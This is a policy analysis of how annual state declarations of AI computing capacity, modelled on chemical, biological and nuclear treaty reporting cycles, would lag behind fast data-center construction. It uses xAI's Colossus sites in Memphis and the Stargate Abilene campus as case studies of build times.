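# Fast AI data-center construction as a test of annual declarations

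## What is an annual declaration, and how old can its information be?

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement by a state of what facilities or equipment it holds, with enough detail for others to check. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear energy require states to renew these statements every year. Several researchers have proposed that states make similar declarations about AI, telling one another or an international inspectorate where their large computing facilities are and what chips they contain. Annual declarations work well for things that change slowly, but some AI data centers change quickly. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis went from an empty factory to a working data center in months, and a site like that can start operating between two declarations.

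An agreement might require each state to list every AI data center running on 31 December and to submit the list by the end of March. Suppose a company switches on a large site on 1 January 2027. The list due in March 2027 covers 31 December 2026, so it correctly omits the site. The next list covers 31 December 2027 and isn't due until the end of March 2028. The site can therefore run for fifteen months before the other parties are officially told it exists, without anyone breaking a rule.

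In this example 31 December is the reference date, the day whose state of affairs the declaration describes. The reporting interval, T, is the time from one reference date to the next, here twelve months. The reporting lag, L, is the time between the reference date and the day the declaration is due, here three months. A site that starts s months after a reference date can lawfully run for

undeclared operating time = (T − s) + L

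before any declaration has to list it. The worst case is a start just after the reference date, which gives T + L. A start on the last day of the period still leaves L. If start dates fall evenly through the year, the average is T/2 + L, or nine months in the example. The same sum gives the age of the information: on the day before a new declaration is due, the newest one in the inspectorate's hands describes a day almost T + L ago.

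All this assumes that the list covers only working sites. A stricter agreement could also make states list sites under construction. The worst case would then fall from T + L to T + L − B, where B is the build time, measured from the first step that a state must report to the day the chips start working. Reporting construction therefore helps least with the sites that are built fastest. A site that takes two years to build would appear in a declaration before it ran, but one that takes four months might not. If work on a four-month site begins on 1 January 2027, the chips are running by May, eleven months before the first declaration that mentions the site.

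### What a declaration is good for

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that declarations help even when they are false, because a deceptive state has to tell a much more detailed lie. If Russia reports only its total number of intercontinental missiles, a rival needs to know about many bases to prove the total wrong. If Russia reports a number for each base, a single inspection at one base can expose a false report. Deceptive states also contradict themselves by accident. Syria told inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents pointed to acid filtration.

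The inspectors in that case came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civil nuclear programmes to make weapons. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the agency compares states' declarations with other information, such as procurement records or environmental samples, and follows up where they disagree. It also uses the declarations to plan its visits.

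Both uses need a statement to test. An unlisted data center in a satellite photograph from June could be a hidden site, or a lawful new one that no declaration has to mention until the following spring. As the list gets older, more of these innocent mismatches accumulate, and a violation becomes harder to spot among them.

### Three annual cycles

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and monitors parts of the civil chemical industry. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives states 90 days after the end of the calendar year to report past activities at plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's second schedule. Above a threshold of 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, a state must give each plant site's name, owner and address, each plant's main activities and production capacity, and the quantities that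 the site produced, processed or consumed. An AI declaration would contain much the same information, but about chips instead of chemicals.

With T at twelve months and L at about three, the oldest information under this backward-looking return is about 15 months old. A newly declared site that exceeds a second, higher threshold must receive its first inspection within a year of the first declaration of its activity, so inspectors could arrive as late as 27 months after production began. The Convention also requires a forecast of the coming year's activities, which shortens these times for any plant that plans ahead.

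The nuclear equivalent has a longer lag. An Additional Protocol supplements a state's inspection agreement with the IAEA and widens what the state must disclose. Under the model text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book* (2026), states have until 15 May to update most of their declarations for the previous calendar year. One of the items is a description of every building on every nuclear site, with its use and a map. L is therefore 4.5 months and T + L is 16.5 months. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021) gives the same date and adds that a state with no changes to report must still file a "null declaration", which distinguishes a year without changes from a missing return.

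Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly returns called confidence-building measures. These cover, among other things, research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Confidence Building Measures*, the system dates from a 1986 decision, and states "should" submit by 15 April for the previous calendar year. For example, the Office's *How to submit* gives 15 April 2024 as the due date for 2023 data. It also tells governments that a late return is much better than none. That is sensible advice for a scheme that depends on goodwill, but it leaves L without a firm upper limit.

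| Annual return | Due | L | Oldest information (T + L) | Deadline for listing a site that starts on 1 January 2027, on the same calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, past activities | 90 days after year-end | 3 months | 15 months | 30 March 2028 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, confidence-building returns | 15 April | 3.5 months | 15.5 months | 15 April 2028 |
| Additional Protocol, annual updates | 15 May | 4.5 months | 16.5 months | 15 May 2028 |

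Most of the delay comes from T. Even if every state filed on the day after the reference date, the Additional Protocol's 16.5 months would fall only to twelve. States may file early, and the IAEA encourages it, partly to avoid receiving too much data at once on 15 May. But a worst-case estimate has to assume filing at the deadline, because a state with something to hide will use all the time it has.

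A state that has just joined waits longer for its first annual update. If its Additional Protocol enters into force on 1 October 2026, its initial declaration is due within 180 days, by 30 March 2027. The guidelines suggest 31 December 2026 as the "as of" date because it falls within that period. The first annual update is due on 15 May 2028, more than nineteen months after the protocol took effect. No information is older than T + L, but anyone who expected an update in May 2027 must wait another year.

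An inventory with an "as of" date describes a single moment, while annual updates under the Additional Protocol describe activities between a start date and an end date. The difference could matter a lot for AI chips, which are easier to move than a uranium mine. If a state installs 50,000 chips in February and moves them abroad in November, a snapshot on 31 December omits them, but a declaration for the whole year would have to account for them. An AI agreement that copied the annual calendar would therefore benefit from copying the reporting period too.

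### What the AI proposals leave open

As far as public sources show, no treaty in force requires states to declare their AI computing capacity. The main studies of how to verify such declarations discuss future or hypothetical agreements and are vague about when declarations would be due.

Baker comes closest to drafting the obligation. In his hypothetical agreement, states "notify and regularly update" an international organization on the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. The agreement doesn't define "regularly." Baker offers it to show that verification could work using methods nuclear inspectors already know, and says it isn't a policy recommendation.

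His cost estimates do contain a frequency, though for inspections. To work out how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year, Baker uses

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired probability of catching a violation, M the number of chips that a serious violation needs, N the total number of chips in the pool, and F the number of times a year that inspectors must repeat the exercise. For a 90% chance of detection, with 10,000 to 100,000 chips in the violation and a pool of 2.5 billion, he arrives at 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. Those figures follow from the formula only if F is 1. Once a year is enough there because Baker assumes that a violator needs its chips for a year. He also notes that Google's PaLM model took about 6,000 chips and two months to train. If a violation takes two months, F has to be nearer 6 and the work grows sixfold. Declarations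 should follow the same logic: the right interval depends on how quickly someone can do the thing that the agreement forbids, and twelve months has no special standing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways of detecting unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training, from satellites to chips that report their own use. Declarations are used in on-site inspections, where inspectors would read the identifiers on chips and match them to a declared inventory. These inspections could be periodic, continuous or at short notice on suspicion. The paper sets no interval for renewing the inventory. An inspector using a December list the following November might find thousands of chips that aren't on it, and could not tell from the list whether they were unauthorized or had been legitimately added since it was made.

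Wasil and colleagues want warning signs to be "early", meaning before a state gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage. A 16-month-old inventory could meet that standard if advantages took years to build up. It is much harder to defend if a large site can start up and finish a training run within those 16 months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes instead to locate chips once, through self-reports with physical inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and then to monitor them with security cameras or tamper-resistant features on the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. If this worked, the age of the last declaration would matter much less, since the monitoring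 would keep the information current. But they say many of the technical parts still need years of research. The simpler version, in which inspectors count chips, works only at sites that someone has already told them about, and the summary of the proposal gives no schedule for reporting new ones.

So the annual cycle is something that AI policy might borrow from older treaties. None of these proposals argues for it.

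### How outsiders size and date a data center

Whether a 15-month gap is tolerable depends on how much computing can start up during it. Many of the public estimates come from a database of large AI data centers run by the research organization Epoch AI. The database's guide, *Methodology*, uses two measures of size.

The first is IT power, the power that the computing hardware needs, without cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI puts total facility power 20 to 50% higher, so two correct figures for the same site can differ by that much. IT power is also a capacity, and a site's average consumption tends to be 60 to 80% of the most it could draw.

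The other measure is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a site's computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak performance. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the AI chips at a site and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the world's total at roughly 15 million H100e when the database opened, and that total has surely grown since.

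The amount of computing that a megawatt supports varies. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a site with 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts (MW) of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. By late 2028, Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A declaration that gave only megawatts would miss most of the increase in computing.

H100e measures computing speed. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers in the run. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful AI systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. At full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100e would perform that many operations in 14 hours. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so a few days is more realistic, which is still a very small part of a 15-month gap.

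Epoch's estimate of IT power usually starts from the roof. AI chips give off so much heat that most modern sites have cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can see it. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate the cooling capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

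where the overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The method can also go badly wrong. Epoch once took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. When the number and type of chips are public, Epoch works from those instead, and trusts the result more.

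Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW in November 2026. Epoch's own analysis suggests that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Applying that margin to the Abilene figure gives a range of roughly 590 to 1,150 MW. The Abilene estimate is probably more accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch could compare six sources on the power of each building there.

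The factor of 1.4 covers uncertainty in power only. Where the chips are unknown, Epoch infers them from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which adds a second uncertainty to the H100e figure. Many sites are also missing from the database, which Epoch estimates covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 78%.

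Epoch AI dates the start of construction from visible land clearing or a permit. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, when the weather allows, but sharp ones are sporadic. The recorded date is therefore often the date of an image or a document, which is somewhat later than the event itself. If the start is recorded two months late, the build looks two months faster than it was.

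The end date is less certain. Unless there is direct evidence that a site is drawing power, Epoch assumes it starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment hasn't appeared by then, Epoch waits until it does. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from the first power draw and others from the day a computing cluster comes online.

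An error of a month or two in the 150-day default matters little for a campus that takes two years to build, but it is a quarter to half of the construction time for a site that takes four months. The default can't be used for a retrofit, a data center inside an existing building, because it counts from the roof, which was there before the project began. Dating those sites requires direct evidence of when the machines were installed and when they started running.

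## How fast were the Memphis data centers built?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed its first large data center in a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. The company named it Colossus, and most people now say Colossus 1, because a much larger Colossus 2 followed in another part of the city. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and runs it under the name SpaceXAI.

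xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. At that speed a company could finish almost three such sites, one after another, between two annual reference dates. But most accounts repeat the number without saying which 122 days it covers. At Colossus 1 both the start and the end of the build time B are open to argument. Depending on the choice, the same project took anywhere from 19 to 176 days.

### From a video call to 100,000 chips

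According to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, Musk was told that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months and thought waiting that long would mean certain defeat, so he looked for an empty factory in good condition. Daily Memphian's *Behind the Musk deal* (2024) reports that Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber (the local business association), pitched the city to him on a video call on 10 March 2024. Quartz also reports that xAI began working with Memphis officials in March.

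The day xAI chose the factory isn't public. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) says the company selected its Memphis site only in June. That is probably too late, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a road appeared on the site. If the road was connected to xAI, the company chose the factory between 10 March and 24 April.

The public found out about the project on 5 June, when the Greater Memphis Chamber announced it. The chamber's release, *Velocity meets potency* (2024), described the project as still awaiting approval from the local economic development agency and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company. By Epoch's date, work had already been under way for six weeks. The city councilwoman for the district told Michigan Public (2024) that she first heard of the project that day. According to ProPublica,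 no elected body had to review the plan because xAI asked for no tax incentives.

On 22 July Musk posted that training had started at about 4:20 that morning. *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) reported that the training run was using 100,000 H100 chips. On 2 September Musk posted that xAI had brought its 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend. The two posts can't both describe the day when all 100,000 chips first ran, and the July post most likely refers to the first training on part of the cluster.

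Epoch's series fits that reading. It lists Colossus 1 at 25,000 H100e and 35 MW of IT power on 11 August, and at 100,000 H100e and 139 MW on 2 September. But the September entry does little to confirm Musk's account, because it probably relies on it. The entry has the same date as his post, and Epoch mentions no satellite observation to support it.

### Which 122 days?

Musk said of the September milestone, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." Counting back from 2 September gives a start date of 3 May. This agrees with xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, which dates the groundbreaking to May 2024, and is nine days after Epoch's date for the road.

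Some accounts end the 122 days in July. Measured AI's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, for example, reports that the build came online that month. The build would then have begun on about 22 March, twelve days after the video call and a month before anyone recorded work at the site, which seems much less likely. The headline on Hetzner's article gives a third version, "three months from start to finish", which works only if the start is the public announcement on 5 June, 89 days before 2 September.

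A fair figure for the time from the start of work to the announced completion of the first 100,000 chips is 122 days, or 131 using Epoch's start date. The end date is more doubtful, because an announcement that a cluster is online doesn't prove that every chip in it had electricity.

### How many chips had power?

Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said in a press release reprinted by TechPowerUp that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and each one at Colossus holds 64 chips.

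If training began on 22 July, 19 days after the first rack arrived, then the rack arrived on 3 July. Counting the 19 days back from September would put its arrival on 14 August, three days after 25,000 chips were already running by Epoch's timeline. The 19 days therefore ended in July and measure how quickly xAI could start training on the first part of the machine. Reaching the announced 100,000 chips took 61 days from the arrival of the first rack.

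The first part of the cluster was much smaller than Musk's July post suggested. Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that xAI had about 32,000 chips at that point and would have the rest online by the fourth quarter. Electricity was even more limited. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on the cluster, puts the site's supply in July at 8 MW, from a substation that could deliver at most 50 MW.

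Epoch's figure of 139 MW for 100,000 chips works out at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. At that rate, 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 chips, and 32,000 chips would need about 44 MW. But xAI also had mobile generators. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, says the first ones arrived four months before the site powered up in September, or around May. It isn't clear how much electricity they supplied in July, so we can't tell how many chips took part in the first training.

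The same problem affects the September date. Even if the substation delivered its full 50 MW, running 100,000 chips at capacity would have required another 89 MW from elsewhere, plus power for cooling. Lockwood notes that portable gas generators were meeting the demand that month but does not give their total output.

Lockwood also describes the cluster as four halls of 25,000 chips each. Epoch's August figure equals exactly one hall, so xAI would have had to switch on the other three in the 22 days before Musk's post. This is possible if crews were fitting out all four halls at once. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, reports seeing all four in operation on a later visit. Supermicro, which made half of the racks, paid for his article, and Musk's team approved the visit. Supermicro published the account in December 2024, so the first 100,000 chips were running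 by the end of that year at the latest, and by early September if Musk is right.

### Doubling in 92 days

xAI says it then doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Epoch's dates for 100,000 and 200,000 are 2 September 2024 and 17 February 2025, which are 168 days apart.

xAI's own figures don't fit a continuous build either. The company gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, but its 122 days for the first batch and 92 for the second total only 214, which leaves 62 unaccounted for. The simplest explanation is that xAI paused after the first batch and counted the 92 days from when it began installing the second. If it finished on 17 February, it would have begun that installation in mid-November.

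Alternatively, the doubling may have finished earlier than Epoch's date. Epoch chose 17 February partly because xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, which shows that the chips were there by then but not when they started running. If the 92 days had followed directly from 2 September, they would have ended on 3 December. But a December finish would fit the 276 days only if work began in early March, before Musk's call with Townsend.

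Colossus 1 reached its present size in July 2025, when xAI added 30,000 newer B200 chips and brought the total to 276,000 H100e. Decent outside evidence supports that total. When the AI company Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the whole site, it described the site as having more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 chips.

Epoch cut its estimate of the site's capacity to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, while xAI was replacing the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and restored it in November. If the cooling equipment was a good guide to what was running, an inspector visiting in October would have found a quarter less computing capacity than in August.

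### What made the speed possible

Reusing an existing building saved xAI the most time at the first Memphis site. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the site as "erected from scratch", but the walls and roof were already there. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a filing for investors, says that xAI used the shell of an existing factory, and compares the result with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center on an empty site. The two aren't directly comparable, because a large part of those two years goes into putting up a building, which xAI didn't have to do.

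xAI also did several jobs at once that builders would normally do in order. Mobile generators were arriving in about May, before the project had its approvals and well before the grid could supply it. When Kennedy visited during construction, crews were still moving heavy power cables into place while racks were coming online. At 64 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,560 racks, so the 61 days after the first delivery required an average of about 26 racks a day. Dell supplied the half that Supermicro didn't.

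xAI also needed chips, which were hard to get in 2024. According to Hetzner, it got a head start by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. For the doubling, Musk still had to get 50,000 of the newer H200 chips, which may account for some of the missing 62 days.

Temporary gas power let xAI run the chips months before the grid connection was ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a May 2025 statement by the Memphis utility that the site was receiving 150 MW, 142 MW of it through a new substation. This was enough for the first 100,000 chips, which Musk had said were online eight months earlier. In the meantime, xAI had kept adding turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, when, according to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15. The company removed the extra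 turbines after public complaints.

### Colossus 2

The second site also started with an existing building, a property of about a million square feet on Tulane Road that xAI bought for almost $80 million. Lockwood dates the purchase to March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing beside the building to 28 February.

On 8 September Epoch counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines weren't fully connected and Epoch records no working chips for that date. By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch estimates that the site had computing power equal to 278,000 H100s, using 239 MW. SpaceX says this cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, each of which Epoch counts as roughly two and a half H100s. The cluster had nearly three times the computing power of the first stage of Colossus 1, from a similar number of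 chips.

The first cluster started working between 192 and 233 days after land clearing began. SpaceX says it took 91 days, but doesn't say when the count started. It can't have started with the land clearing, because counting back 91 days from Epoch's 41-day window gives a start between 9 June and 20 July 2025, more than three months into the project. Infobae, drawing on SemiAnalysis, reports that xAI needed six months to install the first 200 MW of cooling alone. The 91 days probably cover the installation of the computing equipment and perhaps the last of the cooling.

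Counting from the first visible work, xAI's first project took 131 days and its second took at least 192, although the second was also larger and needed its own power plant. By SpaceX's headline figures, the time fell from 122 days to 91.

That plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power station. *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time, and that Mississippi's regulators had decided portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. By July the site had 69 temporary turbines and a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

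SpaceX says the second cluster, 110,000 of the newer GB300 processors, took 64 days. If those 64 days had begun as soon as the first cluster was finished in October, the new chips would have been running by about 22 December at the latest. But Epoch still put the site at 278,000 H100e on 13 January 2026. Its figure for 6 April was 556,000. So SpaceX again seems to have counted from the start of a particular stage of the work rather than from the end of the previous one.

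The largest increase came next, between 6 April and 15 June, when Epoch's estimate rose from 556,000 to 1,112,000 H100e and from 490 to 946 MW. In those ten weeks, xAI added twice the computing capacity of Colossus 1. The evidence for this is indirect. In its filing, SpaceX said only that it expected to add at least 220,000 more GB300s. Since the site had enough cooling and power for them, Epoch concluded that they had been added. Epoch had earlier forecast the same total for 1 July. The date of the increase could easily be a few weeks off.

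### Musk's gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was already running at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch responded that a satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's current estimate for 13 January is lower, at 239 MW of IT power, because the site had more cooling than its working chips needed. Epoch's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, which would raise even the 350 MW figure to only 490 MW.

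SpaceX was more careful in its June filing, where a false number could bring legal trouble, and claimed about 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. On Epoch's April estimate, Colossus 2 had about a third of the 1.5 GW Musk had promised for that month. Colossus 2 alone came close to his January figure in mid-June.

An inspectorate that relied on Musk's posts would have recorded the gigawatt of capacity about five months early. Company announcements are poor evidence of when a data center started operating, though they may still be useful as warnings that construction is under way.

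### Did the autumn batches arrive?

Musk gave a new timetable in late September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He said xAI would switch on 220,000 GB300s that weekend, another 220,000 by the end of November and a final 220,000 by the end of December. He also said the site was already running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, which is 110,000 more GB300s than Epoch's June estimate implies.

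Epoch AI still estimated Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November. By 30 November it had raised the estimate to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, without saying whether xAI had switched on more chips or Epoch AI had corrected an old estimate.

New capacity seems the more likely explanation. Epoch's figures for the next two largest sites, New Carlisle and Abilene, didn't change between the two dates, so it hadn't revised its method for every site. Power and computing capacity at Colossus 2 both rose by about a third, as they would if xAI had installed more of the same chips. On both measures, the increase is almost exactly half the growth that Epoch had forecast between June 2026 and February 2027, which would fit a partly complete expansion. The electricity was also available. If cooling and other overhead add 40% to the hardware's power use, Epoch's default for a company like xAI, the 1,775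 MW that Gaffney reports for July would support nearly 1,270 MW of computing hardware.

The chips using the extra 300 MW could have started at any time in the five months from June to November. Epoch's detailed record of the site dates from August, and its latest satellite image from 23 June, so the 946 MW published on 6 November was probably the June estimate carried forward.

Under either explanation, Epoch's estimates don't support Musk's timetable. One batch of 220,000 GB300s equals about 556,000 H100e by Epoch's conversion, but the increase was only 363,000 H100e, about two-thirds of a batch. Two full batches on top of the June level would have brought the site to about 1,860 MW by the end of November. Epoch estimates 1,246 MW, and its usual margin of error reaches only about 1,740 MW. At least one of the first two batches was therefore probably late or incomplete, unless Epoch was again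 some weeks behind. No public evidence yet settles whether xAI met the December date.

### Build times by starting point

An agreement that required states to report sites under construction would have to define which step counts as the start. For Colossus 1, the dates of several possible steps are known or can be worked out, and the choice changes B by months. The decision to build is the hardest to use because it leaves no public trace; its earliest plausible date is 10 March 2024, when the first known talks took place. The arrival of the first rack is much easier to define, but it reached Memphis less than three weeks before training began.

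There is no public date for either the decision or the first rack at Colossus 2. The table's last column shows the time to the first complete cluster. Musk dates the completion of Colossus 1's first cluster, which had 100,000 chips, to 2 September 2024. Colossus 2's first cluster, which had about 110,000, was completed at some point between 8 September and 19 October 2025.

| Site | Starting point | Date | Days to first training | Days to first complete cluster |
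|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | First known talks (earliest date for the decision) | 10 March 2024 | 134 | 176 |
| Colossus 1 | Start of work, according to Epoch AI | 24 April 2024 | 89 | 131 |
| Colossus 1 | Start of work, implied by xAI's 122 days | 3 May 2024 | 80 | 122 |
| Colossus 1 | Public announcement | 5 June 2024 | 47 | 89 |
| Colossus 1 | First rack, implied by Nvidia's 19 days | 3 July 2024 | 19 | 61 |
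| Colossus 2 | Land clearing, according to Epoch AI | 28 February 2025 | Not public | 192 to 233 |
| Colossus 2 | Unstated start of SpaceX's 91 days | 9 June to 20 July 2025 | Not public | 91 |

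## Are other sites built as fast?

Few sites outside Memphis have been built nearly as fast. The first building of a large AI data center on bare land usually takes well over a year, while the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 took about four months. Most of the extra time goes into the building and its power supply. Filling a finished hall with chips takes a few months, so even a slow project can add a lot of computing capacity quickly near its end.

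### Abilene, building by building

Work on the campus in Abilene, Texas, started at almost the same time as work on Colossus 1. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-center programme for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The developer Crusoe is responsible for the eight buildings, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024, five weeks after the road appeared at Colossus 1. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe began vertical construction in September 2024, the month Musk announced that 100,000 chips were online in Memphis.

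Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch thinks the first building was fully operational by 26 September, with 50,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. That was 483 days after land clearing, 352 more than Colossus 1 needed for its first 100,000 chips. Most of the extra time, about 300 days or a little more, passed before any racks arrived. Abilene then took 88 to 117 days from the first rack to a full building, while Colossus 1 took 61 days to install slightly less computing power.

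Cleanview counts twelve months from the start of vertical construction and calls this the fastest build it has measured. It presumably leaves retrofits out of the comparison.

| Date | Buildings running | H100e | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2025 | None | 0 | Satellite image; Oracle had begun delivering racks that month |
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | Satellite image, and Crusoe's announcement four days later |
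| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | Expected completion date in a state filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | Epoch's estimate, a month after a post by Oracle |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | Epoch's estimate from the progress of earlier buildings |

The later dates are less certain than the first. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operational, with 0.6 GW of total power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for two buildings. Epoch then moved the third and fourth buildings to late May and delayed the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Even late May may be too early, because Cleanview, citing a press release from Crusoe, reports that the third and fourth buildings weren't online in June. Crusoe had planned to finish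 them in March.

Oracle made a firmer statement on 10 September, when it told investors that it had delivered six buildings and 618 MW to the customer. Four of them therefore started up in the 141 days after Oracle's April post, but nobody outside the project can say exactly when.

Epoch estimated a date of 1 November for the last two buildings. It reasoned that the eighth building in March 2026 looked much as the third had in September 2025, and that the third then needed seven more months. By Epoch's revised dates, the third needed nearly eight months, which would move the estimate to 18 November. Epoch's list at the end of November gives the campus its full 1,019,000 H100e, but Oracle had announced no date for those two buildings when it spoke to investors in September.

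Abilene's construction time depends on which building marks its completion. The first building was working 16 months after construction began, when the campus had an eighth of its present capacity. The last was finished after 29 months, and six buildings with 764,000 H100e were already running before then. If an agreement required states to declare a data center on completion, a builder could leave the last building unfinished and run the rest undeclared. Counting from the first chips avoids that problem, but the declared capacity is soon far too low. A workable record has to give a date and capacity for each phase, meaning each part of the campus that opens separately.

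The boundary of the Abilene campus is debatable. OpenAI planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but withdrew, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project with Crusoe. Epoch lists the expansion as a separate data center and expects its last phase in November 2027. An inspector who counted both as one site would conclude that Abilene is still under construction.

The first buildings also had outages. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that the campus went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment.

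### The Stargate sites still at zero

Stargate has six more sites in the United States. In mid-2026 Epoch still showed all six with no working chips.

| Site | Start of work | Latest dated state | Epoch's estimate for operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | April 2026: steel frames on three of ten buildings | First building August 2027, last November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | March 2026: frame and roof under way on the first building | Whole site by the end of 2028 |
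| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | October 2025 | November 2026: buildings up, but without power | Whole site by the end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Late 2025 | April 2026: some land cleared | Unknown |
| Saline Township, Michigan | December 2025 | March 2026: groundwork for the first building | Whole site by the end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | January 2026 | July 2026: two buildings about half roofed | Whole site by the end of 2028 |

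The clearest contrast with Memphis is in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* dates the start of work to 1 October 2025. On 6 February 2026, 128 days later, crews were beginning the foundations of two buildings. By Musk's account, the first stage of Colossus 1 was within three days of completion at the same point.

The four end-of-2028 dates shouldn't be read as independent forecasts of slow construction. In New Mexico, Epoch took the end of 2027 from a stormwater permit and added a year for caution. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* also adds a year, to an estimate of the beginning of 2028 based on a typical build time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* bases its date on when the utility will supply full power, plus a possible one-year extension. Only Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes its date from an environmental analysis of the whole site. All four dates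 are also for the last building. At Abilene the first building was running 13 months before the last, and the builder at Milam told regulators it would hand over its first building by October 2026. Some of these sites could easily have working chips in 2027.

Shackelford is the only one of the six sites with an estimate for every building, and the estimate for its first building has moved later. The developer, Vantage, promised to hand over that building in late 2026, and Epoch's earlier series had it running on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* now takes the completion date in a state filing, 15 February 2027, and adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. The first chips would then start in mid-August 2027, about two years after land clearing.

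Lordstown may never be a large site. It is mainly a factory for AI servers, and Epoch expects the data center there to need no more than 0.3 GW.

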